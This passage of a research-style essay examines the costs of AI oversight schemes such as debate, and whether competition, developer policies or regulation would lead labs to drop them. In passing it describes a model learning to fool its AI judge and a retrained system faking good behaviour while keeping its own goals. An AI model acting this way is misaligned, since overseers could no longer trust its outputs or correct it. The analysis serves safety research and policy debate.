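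The theory is also still changing. The first version of the prover-estimator proof defined stability incorrectly, an error that has since been fixed. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol's guarantee holds only on average across questions, while *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees. None of these proofs shows that ordinary training would find the strategies they describe, so they are better evidence that a flat tax is possible than that a developer would get one.

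### More work for the same number of people

Oversight can also become more expensive because there is more to oversee, even if no single task gets harder. The number of hours people can work hardly changes, while Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Epoch expects that pace to slow.

Suppose a company has 100 reviewers who each work 2,000 hours a year and spend 11 minutes on a judgment. They can judge about 1.1 million tasks a year, or 11% of 10 million. If the number of tasks grows 4.6 times a year, the same reviewers would cover 2.4% after one year and 0.5% after two. Keeping the share at 11% would take 460 reviewers after one year and about 2,100 after two. If the agents used all the extra compute on harder tasks, the number of tasks would stay the same, and the reviewers' workload would change only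 with the difficulty of each review.

The company may not need people to check a constant share of tasks. A sample of 400 judgments gives an equally good estimate of the average error rate for a million tasks or a billion, so the cost of human review per task falls as volume grows. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 10,000 ends in disaster, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 tasks and find no failures, which takes 5,500 hours. If the company can tolerate only a fixed number of disasters a year, the acceptable failure rate has to fall as volume grows, and the number of checks rises in proportion.

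Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that limits on verification will restrict how much of AI's work is useful. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as compute and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying it is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the wage of an expert reviewer, *t* is how long it takes for the quality of the work to become clear, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while an investment may take years to succeed or fail. The verifiable share is the fraction of all tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people and that people can also afford to check.

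Catalini and colleagues expect agents' abilities to grow faster than people's capacity to check them. They also think automation will erode expertise, because junior workers learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents take over. If reviewers had a quarter less experience, the same check would cost a third more at the same wage.

Cheaper agents alone would not reduce the verifiable share as defined in the model. Suppose agents can do 30 of 100 kinds of task cheaply and people can afford to check 24 of those, so the verifiable share is 24%. If agents improve until they can do 80 and people can afford to check 36 of them, the verifiable share rises to 36%. But the checkable part of what agents can do falls from 80% to 45%, and the number of kinds of task that agents can do but people can't afford to check rises from 6 to 44. The model therefore supports a rise in unchecked work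 more clearly than a fall in checked work. The verifiable share would shrink only if expertise declined quickly enough or expert wages rose faster than experts' efficiency.

The argument also depends on people doing the verifying. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because models share blind spots. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and an AI checker catches 90% of the mistakes. If the checker's misses are independent, 1% of all answers are wrong and get through. If the checker can never detect half of the mistakes but catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% get through, and a second copy of the checker would reduce that only to 5.05%. Using more compute for such checkers raises the tax without making the work much safer.

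The DeepMind training experiment gives this warning partial support. Without a critic, the AI judge's growing approval was false confidence. But adding a critic delayed this even though the critic shared all its parameters with the solver, so a shared origin did not make the check useless. It's unclear how far that result extends to work the judge could not do by itself.

A developer could test for shared blind spots by having people grade a sample of the answers the AI checker approved. In a sample of 400 from the example above, they would expect to find about 4 mistakes if the checker's misses were independent and about 23 if it could not detect half the mistakes. The test works only if people can recognise mistakes that both models missed, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder.

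## Whether competition would make developers drop the schemes

Even a scheme that developers can afford may go unused if their rivals save money by doing without it. The argument that competition would push out debate and amplification has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The schemes cost more than the methods that rivals use.
2. The gap becomes large for the most capable systems.
3. Customers or rivals punish a developer who bears the extra cost.
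4. Nothing compels every developer to bear it.
5. Developers therefore drop the schemes, or never adopt them.

Christiano makes competitiveness a requirement of his research because developers might drop a scheme that isn't competitive. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said he wants aligned AI to do things as effectively as any other AI, and that this matters much less to Yudkowsky. Once AI is the most efficient way to get things done, he said, people who distrust it may have no comparable alternative, and agreeing to do without it could be a very hard coordination problem.

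There is good evidence that the schemes cost more than RLAIF. In the earlier worked example, adding a critique made a judged answer cost about 1.8 times as much, and in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, a training step with a critic cost roughly four times as much as one without. But the comparison assumes that RLAIF produces an equally good model, and in DeepMind's experiment it did not, because the RLAIF model learned to fool its judge.

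The evidence that the gap becomes large is much weaker. It comes from theory about obfuscated arguments and from guesses, such as Ofer's that building an aligned system by amplification could take up to a hundred times as long. No published experiment has measured the cost of either scheme at several levels of difficulty, so the rest of the argument has to be tested against a range of possible extra costs.

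### How much extra cost a market will bear

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests that a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. If several companies have equally capable models, a company that charges 10% more could lose many customers in the long run, especially those whose software calls the model directly and can easily call another. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safety measures that blocked some legitimate uses. Competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike adds that the products differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the reason.

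His threshold applies to products that are close substitutes. OpenRouter sold both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, and at the prices used earlier, output from the first cost 25 times as much as output from the second. Customers will evidently pay far more than 10% extra for a model they consider better. A 10% tax matters most to a developer whose model is no better than its rivals' in any way that customers notice.

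The threshold also applies to the cost of each use, but debate adds most of its cost to training. In the earlier illustrations, that cost was 6% to 35% of the compute bill, and the share would shrink as use grew.

Debate training that continues after release doesn't get this relief. In the earlier example, debating 10% of traffic raised the cost of serving by 35%. If a developer charged twice what serving cost and passed on the increase, its prices would rise by 17.5%, well above Leike's limit of 10%. To stay under that limit, it would have to debate less than 6% of traffic, which would leave about a 30% chance that none of 20 independent bad actions was debated. The developer could lower that chance only by choosing which traffic to debate, as Gooen proposes.

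Leike sets a far higher threshold for AI systems that do alignment research. These systems don't produce anything for sale, and he thinks companies ought to share what they find, so a tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable. Suppose the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development cost without supervision of the AI researchers. A tax of 1,000% would make that work cost 11 times as much, or 11% of the development cost.

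The example holds only if the tax stays about the same from one generation of models to the next. If it rose to 10,000% for the following generation, the alignment work would cost 101% of the cost of developing the model. Leike also considers a case in which researchers need to find only one solution that works for all later systems. The total cost then has to be less than people can raise in time.

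A high tax on research is still a problem if it causes delay. Leike warns that if alignment research can't keep up with AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he calls a very difficult coordination problem. Developers could tolerate debates that run in parallel with the research much more easily than debates that hold up each step.

### A race to be first

Leike's thresholds apply to companies that sell similar products year after year. Competition is harsher if the first developer to reach some level of capability gains a lasting advantage. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, and thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap is only a month. If the gap is a month, a short delay for safety could decide which developer gains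 that advantage.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this kind of race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

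Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all the teams have chosen the same *s*. One team then lowers its *s* by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*.
- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

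*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if this is more than 1.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle on *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, they settle on *s* = 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%.

In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. With a lower alignment tax, each unit of safety would reduce speed by only δ units, and the developer with the highest *c* − δ*s* would win. Repeating the calculation then gives *s* = *μ*/(δ*en*).

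| Teams | Original model | Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | Safety costs a fifth as much (δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |

In the five-team race, reducing the cost of safety to a fifth removes the danger, whereas halving the enmity only reduces it from 80% to 60%. In this model, research that makes debate cheaper could therefore do more than better relations between developers, although both help.

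The model also predicts compromise more often than abandonment. Teams give up safety altogether only when capability hardly affects who wins (*μ* close to 0). Otherwise they cut it until further cuts aren't worth the risk. A developer behaving this way might use debate a fifth as much as it thought wise, which would still be partial adoption but would leave a lot of risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster in a two-team race rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability, or both teams'. AI developers publish benchmark scores and compare them, so the real contest is probably closer to these cases than to the one with no information.

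These figures illustrate how incentives interact and are not forecasts. The model has a single winner, although several AI companies have sold similar products side by side for years. Its teams also know exactly how much danger they are accepting, and a disaster harms them as much as anyone. Developers who underestimated the danger would cut safety further.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Competition could also defeat a scheme by making developers start from a system that the scheme can't make safe. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Kokotajlo considers methods, including debate and amplification, that build on existing machine learning techniques. He conjectures that the most advanced AI will come from combining the best algorithms with the best training objectives and the best data or environments, and that leaving out any of them carries a major penalty. A developer then has two options:

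- It can train a system from scratch to win debates. This replaces the best objectives and data with whatever the safety scheme requires, so the system will be uncompetitive.
- It can build the most advanced system it can and then retrain it to debate. By then the system may have goals of its own, and it could learn to behave well during retraining without giving them up.

Commenters challenged the dilemma in two ways. One commenter thought that predicting text might be enough to make a system competitive, because language contains most of the structure that high-level thinking requires. Text can't teach fine motor control, but that doesn't matter if the first very advanced system is meant to help build the next one.

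Another commenter preferred to train an agent and a question-answerer together, with each update improving both, so that the question-answerer would know everything the agent knew. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing *StarCraft*, would have played nearly as well if it had also had to answer questions. The commenter thought it probably would, since answering questions about what the system already knows might take only a constant amount of extra work, but called this an empirical question.

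Kokotajlo later moderated his claim, writing that the dilemma would not really arise if the most advanced AI turned out not to behave like an agent with goals. A later comment in the thread concluded that this had mostly happened, since models trained only to predict text were probably not agents in the relevant sense.

Current practice resembles the second option. Kenton and colleagues applied debate training to a model that Google had already built by ordinary means, so they did not have to give up the best objectives or data. That removes most of the competitive penalty Kokotajlo predicted. The risk of retraining a system that already has goals remains, and it may have grown since the discussion, because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on long tasks. A developer could reduce the risk by starting debate training before most of that reinforcement learning, or by mixing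 the two, as the commenter suggested. Nobody has published a comparison of what these approaches cost.

### Whether oversight could pay for itself

Competition would not push developers to drop the schemes if the schemes made their products better. A developer that can check a model's outputs automatically can train on those checks and has little commercial reason to pay for debate. For other tasks, the reward has to come from some judge, and a judge that is easier to fool produces a worse model, so a critic that keeps the judge accurate is part of the cost of making the product.

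In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio cites OpenAI's o1 models as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, instead of only the final answer, improves both ability and safety. In reply to a reader, AE Studio distinguished techniques that a developer can use for either purpose from techniques that inherently improve both. Debate would belong in the second group if a more accurate verdict made the model both more capable and more honest.

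The larger a company's revenue, the less its product has to improve to recover the extra cost. Suppose a company keeps half of its revenue after the costs of serving customers. To recover the $0.41 billion that tripling the affected training added in the earlier illustration, it would need $0.82 billion in extra sales. That is an increase of 8% for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 1.6% for one with $50 billion. Under the pessimistic estimate, 12.5 times as much training would add about $2.4 billion in costs, which would require increases of 47% and 9%. DeepMind's gain of two percentage points over RLAIF at the peak might be worth 1.6% more sales, but it is hard to believe it would be worth 47%.

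The larger difficulty is that customers often can't tell whether the work has improved, because debate is meant for work that is hard to check. If RLAIF teaches a model to write persuasive but wrong legal advice, some customers may prefer that model until they lose a case. Developers using the cheaper method would then gain customers because of the fault that debate is meant to prevent. Customers who use a model for months and track the results would be harder to mislead, but for work like transit design or medical research, the results may come too late to affect which model they buy.

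Developers also use their own models, and here the reply is more convincing. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, completing most of each task while a person supervised and approved the result. If Claude's research conclusions were persuasive but wrong, Anthropic would waste compute on them. That gives the company a reason to adopt better checking even if no customer asks for it.

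Developers already use enormous amounts of parallel AI labour when they expect it to bring results, so the volume of labour is not an obstacle in itself. *Live Science* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. But a computer could check the finished proof, so OpenAI could tell whether the agents had succeeded. A developer using a similar number of critics would find it much harder to tell whether they had helped.

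### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

The resources companies have put into safety also provide evidence on whether competition drives out expensive measures. The largest public promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it would devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to controlling AI much smarter than people. The plan included using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, a family of methods that includes debate.

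OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, in May 2024. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to that amount. OpenAI routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

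Four people who worked on or closely with the team later estimated to *The New Yorker* that it received 1–2% of the company's compute, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #16*. Researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better chips for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

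OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a small share at first and most of it at the end. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company spread that 20% evenly over four years and its total compute doubled every year, the team's share of the total would fall from 5% in 2023 to about 0.6% in 2026. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the team only a small share of its compute. The team's actual share still appears to have been well below the most natural reading of the pledge.

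Competition was probably one of several causes. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after Sutskever voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then lost the influence he had used to argue for the team's budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The promise was also for research with no immediate use in a product. The episode is good evidence that a safety budget loses out when nobody powerful defends it and nobody outside can measure it, but weaker evidence that developers would drop a method that improves a model they sell.

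### Commitments that depend on rivals

More recent policies refer to competitors openly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. In announcing the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the parts of the new framework that drew criticism.

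Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policies implied that it would pause development or deployment if it couldn't keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

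In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a danger threshold. It had introduced its existing safeguards alone, at "reasonable costs", but thought some of the stronger ones might be impossible without collective action.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the pause with three conditional commitments, which would treat an oversight method differently depending on its cost and on who else used it:

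| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | What it would mean for a scheme like debate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in developing a highly capable model | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It could afford an expensive scheme until it no longer believed it had a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | It will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary | It would pay a tax that its rivals were also paying |
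| One competitor adopts a significantly better measure that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the standard, but won't necessarily delay | An affordable scheme could spread from one company to the next |

The last column is an inference, since the policy does not mention debate. No row covers the main case in the abandonment argument, where an expensive scheme would reduce risk, rivals don't use it and nobody has a clear lead. Anthropic made no promise for that case beyond the goals it publishes and grades itself on. Anthropic's list shows that it had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

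The change is smaller than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the older policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that Anthropic has not weakened any protection already in place. The old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if rivals did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

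Williams and Freund were still concerned about the loss of the commitment to pause. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and without the commitment the company is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Other companies copied the original policy and may now weaken theirs. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, which would have been relatively cheap. On balance they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They note that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold that would trigger a burdensome response.

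Others judged the change more harshly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He writes that many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. If they are right, a company like Anthropic would use debate if it caused a small competitive disadvantage, but not a large one.

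### A safeguard that became cheaper

The safeguards that Anthropic said it could afford include classifiers, models that read requests and replies and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They add to the cost of each use, the kind of cost that Leike thought would drive customers away. When Anthropic's researchers introduced the classifiers in a January 2025 paper, they reported a 23.7% increase in inference compute. A year later, the company described a new version that added about 1%. Most of the saving came from running a check that uses little compute on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

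The first figure is more than twice Leike's 10%, but Anthropic still deployed its classifiers in May 2025. The version it deployed may have cost less than the one in the paper. Anthropic's own policy required the safeguard, so it had a reason to accept the cost and then reduce it. This suggests that a developer might adopt an expensive form of debate if it expected engineers to make it cheaper.

Debate's compute use may be harder to reduce in this way. A classifier has to recognise a fairly narrow kind of content in traffic that is mostly obviously harmless, while a critic has to look for any mistake in work that is often at the limit of the model's ability. A first check that uses little compute could still let developers skip debate on easy answers during training, but it would save little on the hard problems for which they most need debate.

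### Making everyone pay

If the tax fell on every developer, none would lose customers to a rival who avoided it. Anthropic argues that the best way to achieve this would be for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, decide which need to show that their systems are safe, and judge their arguments. Countries would try to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

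Existing laws equalise only a small part of the cost across developers. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. These laws require companies to explain what they do, and a company that trains with RLAIF can do that as easily as one that uses debate.

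The EU AI Act goes further by requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand what the systems can and can't do, though Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how much they have to understand. *The Next Web* reported that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $300 million and tripling the affected training would cost $410 million, so it could be cheaper to pay the fine once than to comply. Losing access to the European market would be a stronger deterrent.

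A rule requiring debate by name would be premature, because nobody has shown that it works on the tasks a regulator would want it for. A rule could instead require developers to give a strong argument that a model won't sabotage the work people give it. Developers would then compete to meet that standard as cheaply as possible, which would favour debate only if it were cheaper than other methods that met it. The regulator would also need to recognise bad arguments about systems that its own experts can't fully check, so it might itself need something like debate.

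Bodkin and colleagues point out another gap, which is that requirements triggered by public release don't cover models that labs use internally, and several recent incidents involved models that were not yet public. Leike's reasoning suggests that a lab could bear a much higher tax on internal alignment work than on a commercial product, but a law that applies only from release would not require it to.

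Rules also cannot remove the whole disincentive. Leike notes that even a developer with no competitors loses money when a model performs worse, costs more to develop or comes out later. If every developer raised prices by 17.5%, none would gain an advantage, but some customers would buy less. A shared rule therefore works best for a moderate tax and might face strong resistance if the tax were 1,000%.

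### Whether any lab uses the schemes

The argument predicts that developers will abandon the schemes, but as of October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier lab using them in production. Some labs might use them secretly, but a company that wanted to reassure the public about its oversight would have a reason to disclose this.

Labs do use cheaper methods related to debate. One OpenAI researcher, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half generations earlier. Anthropic's controls on its own coding agents include automatic reviews, according to the creator of Claude Code, its programming tool. An AI reviewer costs about as much as a single critique, but it has no opponent and isn't rewarded for exposing a flaw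 that another copy has hidden, so it offers less protection against a model that is trying to deceive.

Competition could explain why these reviews are common and debate is not, since a reviewer saves expensive staff time immediately, while debate training costs more and any benefit comes later. But the same pattern would appear if labs were waiting for evidence. Before August 2026, there was no published example of debate training that kept a judge accurate for most of a run near the scale of a commercial model. Even now, the best example covers only mathematics problems, for which a verifiable reward works better.

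A better test would be a task with no automatic check, where debate had clearly improved a model and rivals knew how to copy the method. If labs still declined to use debate there, the likely reason would be competition or the cost of debate. Developers quickly adopted training on human feedback once it made models more useful, whereas OpenAI's superalignment team lost its computing power while the benefits of its work were still distant. Whether labs would adopt debate depends largely on whether it improved work that they and their customers could judge for themselves.
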